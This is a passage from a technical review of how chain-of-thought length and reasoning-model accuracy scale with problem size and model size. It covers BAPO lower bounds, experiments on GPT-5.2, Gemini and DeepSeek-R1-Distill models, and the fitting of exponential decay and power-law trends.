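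A stricter model closes the loophole by requiring the summary to be computable under the same bandwidth limits as the answer. It also matches real transformers better, since the same layers process the prefix and the suffix. The lower bounds still hold in this model, and the chains of thought that work in it are ordinary algorithms.

For majority, the model keeps a running count of the 1s in its chain. On the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, it writes 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and compares the last number with half the length. If it has to write the count in binary, each entry takes about log n tokens, so the total is O(n log n). Real vocabularies include multi-digit numbers as single tokens, so about n tokens would be enough for inputs of ordinary length.

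For triplet matching, the model goes through the list in its chain of thought and, for each entry, writes the number that would complete a match and checks whether the list contains it. Suppose the modulus is 11, the list starts 3, 8, 1, and the last entry is 2. For 3, that number is 6, which isn't in the list. For 8, it is 1, which is in the list, and 8 + 1 + 2 = 11. This takes about two tokens per entry, so O(n) tokens are enough and the lower bound is tight up to a constant.

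For reachability, the chain carries out a graph search and rewrites the status of all n nodes each time it visits a new one, so its length is O(n²). The lower bound grows with m, the number of edges, so the two match in a dense graph, where m is proportional to n². The gap is wide in a sparse graph. With 101 nodes and 303 edges, for example, n² is 10,201 and m is 303. Tomlinson and colleagues leave open whether a chain proportional to m + n could work.

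| Task | Chain must grow at least like | Chain of this order is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, index lookup | no growth needed | one step |
| Majority, n bits | n | n log n |
| Triplet matching, n integers | n | n |
| Reachability, n nodes and m edges | m | n² |
| Pointer chasing, κ hops through n pointers | no rate proved | κ |

Pointer chasing is an exception. The input is a list in which every entry gives the position of another entry, and the task is to start at position 1 and follow the pointers κ times. If κ grows with the list length n, the task is BAPO-hard, so a model can't solve it in a single step. But a model that writes down each position it reaches needs only κ tokens, because attention can fetch the next pointer directly. Following 100 pointers takes about 100 tokens whether the list has 10,000 entries or a million.

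A BAPO-hard task doesn't necessarily require a chain of thought as long as its input. For example, on pointer-chasing instances with κ equal to the square root of n, a perfect solver could have a length exponent of 0.5 without skipping any work.

### Bounds from Turing machines

Before BAPO, most theory on chain length compared transformers with Turing machines or circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t chain tokens. Their construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a chain of T tokens can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can. Both results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training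 would find them.

Getting lower bounds this way is harder. A computer can simulate a transformer using roughly n² operations per token. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) operations, the chain must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens, because a shorter chain would give a faster algorithm. Proving that a chain must grow in proportion to n would therefore require proving that the problem takes n³ time. Almost no proofs beyond linear time exist for concrete problems with reasonably fast algorithms. The method gives almost no information about reachability, because reachability has a linear-time algorithm.

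Some weaker results still hold. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can't solve reachability in directed graphs with chains that grow only as log n, unless a widely believed conjecture about memory use is false. By the simulation argument, transformers also can't solve NP-hard problems with chains of polynomial length unless P = NP. Neither argument carries over to BAPO, whose component functions can compute things that no Turing machine can.

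### Do reasoning models follow the theory?

Tomlinson and colleagues ran a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on majority, triplet matching and reachability. They used n = 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" instances at each size. They designed the instances to be hard to guess. The majority lists had a margin of a single bit, and the "no" graphs had two disconnected halves, with the starting node in one and the target in the other. The graphs had at most 3n edges, so the input grew linearly with n. They left out Claude models, whose interface didn't report the number of reasoning tokens.

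Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 quickly fell to chance accuracy as n grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect on all three tasks at low, medium and high effort, and its token use grew roughly linearly with n. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly at its smallest reasoning budget and much better with more. At n = 101 it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching, or 80 to 90 per entry. For triplet matching, that is about 40 times as many as the algorithm that uses two tokens per entry. Its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75% at the larger sizes.

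GPT-5.2's token use levelled off on two BAPO-easy tasks, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two bit strings were equal, and its accuracy on both was close to perfect even without reasoning. On a third, finding the rightmost even number, token use rose with n but stayed far below the level on the hard tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that real models handle positions less exactly than BAPO assumes.

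This contrast is better evidence for the theory than the straight lines are. Sizes from 5 to 101 cover a factor of 20, and a bound with an unknown constant is compatible with almost any curve over that range. Gemini's curves for triplet matching and reachability appear to flatten, and even that doesn't contradict the bound. But the theory did use the structure of the tasks alone to separate those where GPT-5.2 needs a longer chain as size grows from those where it mostly doesn't.

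Tomlinson and colleagues also limited the length directly by turning off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and telling it to solve the problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and performance got worse as n grew. With 200 words, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at n = 101 on both tasks.

The paper takes the failures at 50 and 100 words to mean that those lengths are below the tasks' token complexity. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because a better-trained model might find a working 100-word chain where GPT-5.2 didn't under that prompt. The success at 200 words is stronger evidence, because it shows that this model needs at most about two words per entry.

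The majority results are less useful for estimating how many tokens a task requires. Without internal reasoning, GPT-5.2 often said it couldn't provide a step-by-step count or went straight to a wrong total, even when the prompt spelled out the counting procedure. With internal reasoning on, it solved the same lists almost perfectly. So a model may fail to use an easy decomposition that is within its ability.

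### Where the theories disagree

Parity takes one bit in BAPO and therefore needs almost no chain. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) reaches the opposite result with a different idealisation, in which each attention head looks at exactly one position and the number of layers and heads is fixed. The paper proves that parity, the median of a list and the middle digit of a product all need chains at least proportional to the input length. For reachability, the chain must be at least proportional to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of nodes.

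An attention head that looks at one position at a time doesn't always need n steps to process n bits. For example, a single head can check whether a list of bits is all ones by going to a zero if there is one. Amiri and colleagues therefore had to show that no similar shortcut works for parity. Their proof fixes some of the input bits so that every attention head looks at a fixed bit. If the chain is short, some of the other bits remain free and influence no token. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the output.

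The disagreement arises because the two models limit different things. In BAPO, any computation may produce the prefix summary, so the parity of the prefix is available without restriction and takes only one bit to send. In the hard-attention model, a fixed number of layers must first compute that parity. For majority, the problem is reversed. According to the circuit theory that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer with enough numerical precision could in principle solve majority without a chain, yet real models fail at it.

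Experiments on tracking tasks support Amiri and colleagues' position. They trained small transformers to compute the parity of lists of up to 500 bits by writing out the running parity. The models still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third value, but failed when they skipped more. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, wrote chains of thought for parity that grew at least linearly with the length of the list.

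*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder relative of parity, in which the model tracks which of 60 possible orientations an object has after a series of rotations. An orientation fits in 6 bits, so the task is BAPO-easy. But without a chain of thought, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3%, and guessing would score 1.7%. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of series with four rotations and 29% of those with eight.

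That a task is BAPO-easy therefore does not guarantee that a real model can solve it without a chain, as Schnabel and colleagues note. For parity, one of the tasks that Laber and colleagues use, the theories predict that chain length either stays constant or grows linearly, and a measured length exponent can help decide which fits better. However, all these lower bounds apply to solvers that get every instance right. If a model's solve rate falls as n grows, its chains can grow more slowly than the bound without contradicting the theory.

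### Constants and model size

The number of parameters N doesn't appear in any of these bounds. In BAPO, a model's size could matter only through the bandwidths *a* and *b*, and nobody knows how those depend on N. Schnabel and colleagues found that larger models generally did better on hard tasks, but every model's accuracy fell as instances grew. They suggest that adding layers or attention heads, or using longer internal vectors, may not raise the bandwidth much.

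Greater depth, at least, seems to let a model do more in each step. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to track the rotations without a chain, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rotations before losing track, so each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the number. In principle, a deeper model could therefore write down fewer intermediate results. But when He and colleagues trained models to write only every second result, or fewer, accuracy stayed at chance. This looks like a failure of training, since a model that can follow 30 rotations in one pass should be able to combine two.

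Results on ordinary mathematics problems are less encouraging for large models. He et al. made three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B answer 500 MATH problems without a chain of thought. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, with the largest doing best. But the share that they solved only with a chain was 52% to 60% and didn't shrink with model size.

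*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) takes a different approach, which does predict an effect of model size. In its theory, the best number of reasoning steps is inversely proportional to how many of a task's underlying dimensions the model's internal states capture. A larger model captures more of these dimensions, so it should need fewer steps.

Shorter chains in larger models are compatible with BAPO as long as the saving is a constant factor. A model that can use twice as many fetched tokens per step might need half the chain, which would lower the prefactor A in the power law for output length. On a BAPO-hard task like majority, the extra bandwidth would not keep the exponent α below 1 as instances grow, because a trained model's bandwidth is fixed.

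## Generating the problems and running the models

In the BAPO theory, parity and index lookup don't need a chain of thought that grows with instance size, while addition and bracket checking probably do. Laber and colleagues use these four tasks partly for that contrast. A short program can also generate endless instances of each and compute the correct answers. The experimenter must also choose how many instances to generate, which models to run, when to stop a run, and how to extract the answer. A mistake in any of these choices can produce a falling solve-rate curve that looks like a limit on the model's ability.

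### Writing the instances

| Task | A random instance of size n | Correct answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | n whole numbers from 0 to 100 | their sum | close to 0% |
| Brackets | n brackets of three types, with one missing about half the time | True or False | 50% |
| Parity | n bits | even or odd | 50% |
| Index | n whole numbers from 0 to 100 and a position | the entry there | about 1% |

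Random generation largely rules out memorised answers, except at the smallest size. A list of 50 numbers has about 10^100 possible versions, so no particular list will have appeared in a model's training data. But only four bit strings have length 2, so the 100 parity instances at n = 2 repeat the same four questions. The smallest instances are still useful as a control, because if a 70-billion-parameter model can't handle two bits or add two numbers, the prompt or the answer checker is probably at fault.

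Larger instances also require the model to carry longer numbers, as well as more of them, because the average sum rises from 100 at n = 2 to 25,000 at n = 500. In the index task, the prompt specifies zero-based positions, where the first entry is number 0, so a model that counts from 1 will return the entry just before the right one. Experimenters can easily detect this mistake if they save the wrong answers, but not if they only log each answer as right or wrong.

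The two yes-or-no tasks have balanced answers only on average, so anywhere from 40 to 60 of 100 bracket strings might be improper. A model that always answered "False" would then score between 40% and 60%. Since every model gets the same 100 strings, the same chance imbalance would affect all of them. Generating exactly 50 instances with each answer at every size would avoid this.

### The bracket shortcut

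The bracket generator first builds a properly nested string. At each step it opens a bracket of a random type with probability 0.6 and otherwise closes the most recent open one, until it has used all n symbols. Then, with probability 0.5, it deletes one symbol at random, which makes the string improper.

Every improper string is therefore one symbol shorter and has odd length. Anyone who knew this could answer by checking whether the length is odd or even. This parity check is easy under BAPO, whereas the intended task is probably hard.

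A model sees one question at a time, so it can't learn from the test how the problems were generated. But an odd length proves that the brackets don't pair up. Although an even length doesn't prove that they do, every even-length string in this test is balanced, so a model that guessed "True" for those strings would always be right.

Deletion causes a second problem because it always makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by one. A single running count therefore settles every instance, regardless of bracket type, even though the task appears to need a stack (a list of the brackets still open, with the latest on top).

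Laber and colleagues noticed the length shortcut and checked for it by counting how many of the 100 answers at each model size contained the word "stack". The word was common at every size and appeared in almost all answers from the larger models. They also read individual answers, which seemed to use a stack.

This is weak evidence, because a chain can mention a stack and still reach its answer by counting. The check is least informative for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which used the word less often. I suspect most of the larger models did work through the brackets, because that is the textbook method, but a word count can't establish it.

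A better test would change one closing bracket to a different type instead of deleting a symbol. The string would still have an even length and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so only matching the types would reveal the error. If a model's solve rate dropped sharply on these strings, the original score depended on counting. Reporting results separately for proper and improper strings would also help, since a model that outputs "True" whenever it fails to track the brackets would do well on proper strings and badly on improper ones.

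### Ready-made generators

Several libraries generate problems with adjustable difficulty, so an experimenter doesn't have to write new tasks:

- **Reasoning Gym** has more than 100 generators covering arithmetic, algebra, logic, graphs and games. Each has its own settings, such as the number of terms in a sum or the number of digits per term.
- **Enigmata** covers 36 types of puzzle, with a difficulty setting for each generator and a program that checks the answers.
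- **KORGym** has more than 50 games, some of which take several turns. Changing the game changes the kind of reasoning, and a new random seed gives a new starting position.
- **GSM-Infinite** writes grade-school word problems. It varies the number of arithmetic operations and, separately, the amount of irrelevant text around them.
- **CogniLoad**, the set of puzzles about people and their changing attributes, has three independent settings: the number of statements, the difficulty of each statement, and the share of statements that affect the person in question.

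GSM-Infinite and CogniLoad are useful for a scaling study because they separate the length of the input from the work it requires. In the addition task the two rise together, so either could cause a falling solve rate. Puzzle collections like Enigmata cover more kinds of reasoning, but difficulty settings like "easy" and "hard" aren't numerical, so we can't use them to fit an exponent. Any of these problem sets could contain a shortcut like the missing bracket.

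### How many sizes, how many instances

Laber and colleagues use twelve instance sizes: 2, 10, and every multiple of 50 up to 500. They generate 100 instances of each size for each of four tasks, or 4,800 in total. Running five models on each instance at three temperatures gives 72,000 runs.

With 100 instances and a true solve rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the measured rate falls within about 10 points of the true rate 95% of the time. If the true rate is 90%, that margin is about 6 points. If all 100 answers are wrong, the true rate could still be around 3%.

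The margin for comparing two models is wider, about 14 points near a 50% solve rate if their errors are independent, so a 10-point gap at a single size is weak evidence of a real difference. On a plot, sampling error appears as jitter, such as a solve rate that rises between n = 200 and n = 250. A real difference should appear in the same direction at many neighbouring sizes, so it makes sense to fit one curve through all twelve. Reducing the margin for a single model to 5 points would take 400 instances per size.

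The spacing of the sizes suits large models better than small ones. On addition, the fitted decay scale is about 26 for the smallest model and 363 for the largest. The smallest model therefore keeps only 2% of its initial solve rate at n = 100, so nine of the twelve sizes give almost no information about how fast it declines. The largest model still keeps about a quarter of its initial solve rate at n = 500 and never gets close to its floor. Sizes that double each time (2, 4, 8, up to 512) would put several points on the steep part of every model's curve.

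Each model also attempts each instance only once per temperature. This is the most efficient way to estimate an average solve rate, but a rate of 50% could mean that the model always solves half of the instances or that it solves every instance half of the time. Retrying helps only in the second case, so the difference affects how many tokens a correct answer takes. A few repeated runs on the same instances would show which is true.

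### Five models and three kinds of base model

The five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models share a teacher, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists different starting points for them:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Base model | Digits in its tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Qwen2.5-Math | one token each |
| 7 | Qwen2.5-Math | one token each |
| 14 | Qwen2.5 | one token each |
| 32 | Qwen2.5 | one token each |
| 70 | Llama-3.3-Instruct | groups of up to three |

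Only two of the four steps up in size keep the same kind of base model: from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and from 14 to 32 billion. Between 7 and 14 billion, the base changes from a model specialised in mathematics to a general one. Between 32 and 70 billion, the developer, the training data and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) all change. If the 70-billion model does better or worse than the trend from the other four, the experiment can't show that size is the cause. Laber and colleagues acknowledge this confound.

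DeepSeek also distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Laber and colleagues left out. Including it would take little compute and would give a second Llama data point. Comparing it with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would show how much the model family matters at nearly equal size. Another check is to drop the 70-billion-parameter model and see whether the fitted exponents change much, though this shrinks the range of sizes from a factor of 47 to 21.

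### What the tokenizer does to digits

Qwen models use a separate token for each digit, while newer Llama models have tokens for all numbers of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Llama splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. DeepSeek "slightly" changed the distilled models' tokenizers, according to its model card. The change probably doesn't affect how they split numbers, and running each tokenizer on a few numbers would show whether it does.

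The same text therefore has a different number of tokens in the two families. A parity string of 500 bits is 500 tokens for the Qwen models and 167 for the Llama model. Numbers from 0 to 100 average 1.9 digits, so a list entry takes 1.9 tokens on average in Qwen and one in Llama. If the comma and the space after it each take one token in both families, the averages become 3.9 and 3, a smaller relative gap. A running total of 25,000 takes five tokens in Qwen and two in Llama.

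Laber and colleagues count tokens with each model's own tokenizer, which gives the 70-billion-parameter model a lower count than Qwen's tokenizer would give for the same chain. The size of the difference depends on the share of digits in the chains. Decoding every chain to text and recounting it with a single tokenizer would remove the difference. The native count is still the right one for measuring compute, because the model runs once per native token.

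The tokenizer can also affect the solve rate. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* compared otherwise similar models of about 1.45 billion parameters trained with different tokenizers. On arithmetic with three-digit numbers, the model with single-digit tokens got 26% right and the one with Llama 3's tokenizer got 7%. In a separate test, grouping digits from the right raised the average addition accuracy of an existing Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 69.9% to 79.1%, without retraining. Grouping from the right lines up the units, tens and hundreds of the numbers being added.

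*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) suggests why multi-digit tokens make addition harder. Llama 3 has to produce a three-digit result in one step, including any carries, while a model with single-digit tokens produces one digit at a time. The paper's experiments don't involve long chains of thought, which let a model split numbers up, so the effect on the 70-billion-parameter reasoning model may be small.

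Training on arithmetic may also matter more than the tokenizer. In *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a project page comparing small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters got 90% on three-digit problems, while SmolLM2, which is three times larger and also tokenizes digit by digit, got 0%. The switch from Qwen2.5-Math to the general Qwen2.5 between 7 and 14 billion parameters therefore looks at least as worrying as the switch of tokenizer.

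### Temperature

Laber and colleagues run everything at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and treat 0.6, which DeepSeek recommends, as the main setting. According to NVIDIA's page for one of the models, DeepSeek advises staying between 0.5 and 0.7 to avoid endless repetition and incoherent text. The other two settings therefore test whether the findings hold outside the recommended range.

Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but it often sends reasoning models into loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave AIME problems to several open models, including some of the same distilled ones. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter one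 in 37%. Most models also looped more on harder problems.

So a study run near zero temperature would find that small models fail much more often, especially on large instances, partly because of the sampling setting. Looping mostly disappears at higher temperatures, but Pipis and colleagues found that larger models still gave shorter responses on average. They attribute this to small student models learning their teacher's behaviour imperfectly.

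### The token cap and unfinished runs

If a model hasn't finished after 75,000 tokens, Laber and colleagues stop the run and count it as wrong. Some limit is necessary because a looping model might never stop, and counting the run as a failure makes sense because the user gets no answer. But if the cap is too low, a model that only needed more tokens may look incapable.

Other researchers have used much lower caps for the same models. DeepSeek used a cap of 32,768 tokens, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) evaluated the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a cap of 8,192. According to the length fit by Laber and colleagues, that model's correct additions average about 15,000 tokens for lists of a little over 100 numbers, so a cap of 8,192 would have cut off a typical correct answer for lists of that length.

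A cap of 75,000 tokens probably cuts off few chains that were about to succeed, because DeepSeek trained the distilled models on sequences of at most 32,768 tokens. Laber and colleagues mention the difficulty of writing longer chains as one possible limit on capability. An experimenter can test the cap by plotting the output lengths and looking for a cluster of runs at the maximum. If there is one, they can check those runs for looping and rerun the ones that aren't looping with a higher cap.

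Unfinished runs also lower the guessing floor. If a model finishes only 40% of its runs on very long bracket strings and guesses in each of those, it scores about 20% instead of the 50% expected from guessing. In the experiment, the larger models levelled off near 50 correct answers out of 100 on the bracket task, while the smaller ones fell close to zero because they often gave no answer. Fitting every model with the same floor would therefore misrepresent the small models' curves.

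The remedy is to record three outcomes instead of two. Kaiser and colleagues split accuracy into the share of runs that finish and the share of finished runs that are correct:

solve rate = completion rate × correct answers among completed runs

In tests on CogniLoad with a limit of 32,768 tokens for input and output together, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75% of the puzzles and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, solved 76%. Gemini averaged 14,416 tokens and o4-mini averaged 6,232. Gemini was usually right when it finished but often ran out of tokens, so it would probably have scored higher than o4-mini with a larger limit.

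### Reading off the answer

The prompts include an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command \boxed{}. A program checks that the chain of thought has ended, then takes the first boxed answer after it that has the expected format. For sums and list entries, that is any whole number, with or without commas. For the other two tasks, it is "True" or "False", or "even" or "odd", with capitals ignored. The program also accepts answers wrapped in a LaTeX text command, because Laber and colleagues found some of these when they inspected the outputs.

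Searching only the text after the chain of thought avoids picking up answers that the model considered and rejected. Pattern matching also takes little compute and is repeatable, which matters with 72,000 runs. It fails when a model gives a correct answer in a format the experimenter didn't expect, such as "properly nested" instead of "True".

The dangerous formatting errors are the ones that become more common as instances grow. For example, LaTeX writers often type 5,050 as 5{,}050 to avoid a stray space after the comma, and a pattern that allows only plain commas would reject this. This can only happen once sums reach 1,000, at around 20 numbers, so it would lower the solve rate for long lists but not short ones. Reading about 50 rejected answers at a middle size would catch the error.

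### Closed models

With downloadable models, the experimenter controls the temperature and the cap and can read every token. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their leading models on their own servers and usually don't publish the number of parameters, so results can't be plotted against model size. They often hide the chain of thought too, which rules out checking it for loops or for the word "stack", and output length has to come from the provider's count of reasoning tokens. Leaving the reasoning out of the response doesn't save tokens, because the model still generates it, according to the documentation of Vercel, a company that routes requests to many providers.

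Those token counts aren't in a common unit. Of the models tested in *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), only Gemini 2.5 Pro used a separate token for every digit, while the others grouped up to three digits per token. Gemini may have used more tokens than GPT-5.2 on the tasks of Tomlinson and colleagues partly because it needs more tokens to write the same numbers.

Most providers also let the user choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI's documentation lists effort levels of none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though not every model supports all of them. Other providers use a thinking budget, a maximum number of reasoning tokens. A budget that is too small has the same effect as a low token cap, and Tomlinson and colleagues found that it lowers performance substantially.

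Effort should stay fixed while the instances grow, and each level should get its own pair of curves. Leaving effort at the default isn't enough for a comparison, because defaults differ. The open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 default to max, according to Tinfoil, a company that hosts them. Effort also isn't a fixed percentage of output tokens, as Vercel's documentation warns, and Vercel can change "max" to "xhigh" when it sends a request to a different provider. Some models reject a level they don't support, which is easy to notice, but others accept the setting and ignore it. Running the same instances at the lowest and highest levels and comparing the token counts would reveal this.

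Finally, the experimenter has to switch off tools. A model that can run code solves all four tasks with a line or two of Python, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide notes that some models can also reason between tool calls. With tools on, the solve rate would stay near 100% at every size and the output length would barely grow, so the curves would reflect Python's arithmetic instead of the model's reasoning. Requests should go through the API with no tools enabled, because a chat app may run code without being asked.

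## Fitting solve rate against instance size and model size

For each model, task and temperature, Laber and colleagues counted how many of 100 instances the model solved at each of twelve instance sizes. They fit an exponential decay to these counts, then used a power law to relate the decay scale to model size. The exponential follows from a simple assumption about errors, while the power law is an empirical summary of five models.

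### Errors that add up

Suppose a solution takes k steps, each step goes wrong with a small probability ε, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. The chance of getting every step right is

solve rate = (1 − ε)^k = e^(k × ln(1 − ε)) ≈ e^(−εk)

The last step works because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. If each extra list entry adds c steps, then k = cn and the solve rate is e^(−n/ν), with ν = 1/(cε). The decay scale ν is the average number of entries a model handles per error. A model that makes one error per 100 entries on average has a decay scale of 100 and solves about 37% of lists with 100 entries.

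Zhang and colleagues propose the same relationship as an "accuracy law" for an ideal reasoning model. Under this law, the solve rate is e^(−λκ), where κ is the length of the shortest correct solution and λ is a model-specific decay rate.

Real models can break the assumptions in several ways, and each has a different effect on the curve:

- Errors may become more likely in long chains. If ε grows in proportion to n, the expected number of errors grows as n². The solve rate then stays high for longer and drops faster afterwards.
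- Instances of the same size may differ in hardness. The model loses the hard ones first, and the easy ones leave a long tail.
- The model may notice and repair mistakes. If it repairs a fixed share of them, the curve stays exponential with a larger ν. Repairing nine errors out of ten makes ν ten times as large.
- The number of steps may not be proportional to n, as in the Tower of Hanoi, where a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden failure at a certain number of disks.

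### The fitted form

Laber and colleagues add two parameters to the bare exponential:

solve rate at size n = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

The start is the solve rate the curve would have at n = 0. It can be below 100% if a model sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to instance size. All five models share the same start at a given temperature. The floor is the solve rate that remains on very large instances. The fit treats each count as binomial, with 100 trials and a success probability equal to the curve's solve rate.

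A second equation links the decay scales of the five models:

ln ν = ln C + β × ln(N / 12.7 billion) + deviation

N is the number of parameters, and C is the decay scale that the trend gives a model with 12.7 billion parameters, the geometric mean of the five model sizes. The trend is the power law ν ∝ N^β, and the deviation lets each model sit above or below it. The scaling exponent β sets how fast the decay scale ν grows with N. If β = 1, doubling the parameters would double ν, and if β = 0, model size would make no difference.

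The twelve instance sizes cover some models' decay much better than others', so the five values of ν are not equally reliable. Fitting five separate curves and then drawing a line through those values would ignore this difference.

A hierarchical fit estimates the curves and the trend together. It pulls poorly measured values of ν towards the trend and changes well-measured ones less. It also includes the uncertainty in each curve in the uncertainty in β.

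The fit is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. The prior for β is a bell curve centred on zero, so the fit doesn't assume in advance that larger models are better. The 95% credible interval for β is a range that contains 95% of its updated distribution. The fit assumes that the exponential and the power law are correct, and if either is wrong, the interval is too narrow.

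Laber and colleagues fit two versions, one with a single floor for all five models and one with a separate floor for each. More parameters always allow a closer fit to the data used for fitting, so they compare the versions on held-out counts. At each temperature, they leave out one of the 60 combinations of model and instance size, refit to the other 59, and calculate the probability the fit gives to the missing count. They repeat this for all 60 and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The version with the higher total predicts better.

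### Addition

On addition at temperature 0.6, the shared-floor version predicts better, and its decay scale rises with each increase in model size. The table shows what the fitted decay scales mean for a curve that starts at 100% and has a floor of zero.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Decay scale ν | Size at which it solves half | Solve rate at n = 100 | Solve rate at n = 500 | Errors per 100 entries |
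|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26 | 18 | 2% | about 0% | 3.8 |
| 7 | 67 | 46 | 22% | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 14 | 131 | 91 | 47% | 2% | 0.8 |
| 32 | 212 | 147 | 62% | 9% | 0.5 |
| 70 | 364 | 252 | 76% | 25% | 0.3 |

The half-solved size is ν × ln 2, or about 0.69ν. The last column is 100/ν, which assumes the independent-error model is correct.

The estimate of β is 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the decay scale therefore takes about 2.7 times the parameters (2.3 to 3.7 times across the interval), and making it ten times larger takes about 28 times the parameters. The estimate barely changes with temperature (0.68 at 0.4 and 0.70 at 0.8). Individual models are typically within about 20% of the trend.

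Model size is confounded with base model, but this matters less here than it might have. An ordinary straight-line fit through the logarithms of the five decay scales has a slope of 0.69, with or without the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The slope is about 0.6 for the two steps that keep the same kind of base model, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and from 14 to 32 billion. It is steepest, at 0.97, from 7 to 14 billion, where the base changes from a mathematics model to a general one. Sublinear growth on addition therefore looks fairly solid, though the exponent may be slightly lower than the headline figure.

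Researchers could also test the trend on the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Its 671 billion parameters would give it a decay scale of about 1,700 and a solve rate of about 75% on lists of 500 numbers. However, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it isn't obvious which parameter count to put into the formula.

Laber and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the diminishing returns. Combining information across a long list may depend on a model's depth and the width of its internal vectors, which grow more slowly than its parameter count. Alternatively, long instances may require several abilities at once, such as handling unfamiliar sizes and writing chains longer than those in training, so that performance is limited by whichever ability improves most slowly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

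### Brackets and parity

Not all of the other three tasks behave like addition. These are the estimates of β at temperature 0.6, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Each score is the sum of log probabilities on held-out counts, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Task | β with one shared floor | β with separate floors | Version that predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.77) | shared, −199 against −212 |
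| Index | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) | 0.42 (0.06 to 0.78) | shared, −230 against −233 |
| Brackets | 0.69 (0.31 to 1.06) | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) | separate, −187 against −319 |
| Parity | 0.69 (0.40 to 0.98) | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) | separate, −209 against −336 |

The version with separate floors predicts the held-out counts much better on the two yes-or-no tasks. For brackets, the gap of 132 over 60 held-out counts means that it gave each count about nine times as much probability on average. For parity, the factor is about eight. On both tasks, this version has a much smaller β, with an interval that includes zero.

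No single floor can describe both the larger models, which finish long bracket strings and guess, and the smaller ones, which often give no answer.

If the shared floor is too low, a model that mostly guesses gets a large decay scale and looks more capable than it is. For example, a hypothetical model with a decay scale of 40 and a floor of 50% solves 54% of instances at n = 100, 50.3% at n = 200 and 50% at n = 500. An exponential with a floor of zero would need decay scales of 163, 291 and 721 to match these three rates. Fitting it to all three would therefore give a large decay scale, even though the model does little but guess beyond n = 100. Something like this seems to have happened with the 14-billion-parameter model on brackets, which has a decay scale of 390 with the shared floor and 39 with its own.

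With separate floors, the decay scales on brackets are 27, 42, 39, 45 and 34 from the smallest model to the largest. They improve from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and show no clear trend after that. The main improvement with size is that models finish and guess more often. This is a real change in behaviour, but random guessing is of little use for determining whether brackets match.

The bracket estimate of 0.07 is the lowest across the three temperatures, and the estimates at 0.4 and 0.8 are 0.26 and 0.28. For parity, the three estimates range from 0.25 to 0.34. All of them are positive, so some growth with model size is more likely than none. But with β = 0.25, doubling the decay scale would take 16 times the parameters, compared with 2.7 times on addition. Laber and colleagues conclude that capability grows sublinearly on all four tasks. That is true of the average estimates, but growth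 can be sublinear whether the gain from a larger model is useful or close to zero.

Separate floors can also distort the curves. On addition and index lookup, guessing almost never works for any model, so a common floor close to zero is reasonable. The prior for the floor is rather high, with a median at about 82% of the start. When a model's counts don't reach far enough to determine its floor, this prior probably pulls the floor up and the decay scale down. That would explain why the 70-billion-parameter model's decay scale on addition falls from 364 to 250 when it gets its own floor.

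A cleaner approach would be to fit one curve to the completion rate and another to accuracy on completed attempts. On yes-or-no questions, the second curve's floor would then be 50% for every model, with no need to estimate it.

### A slope through five points

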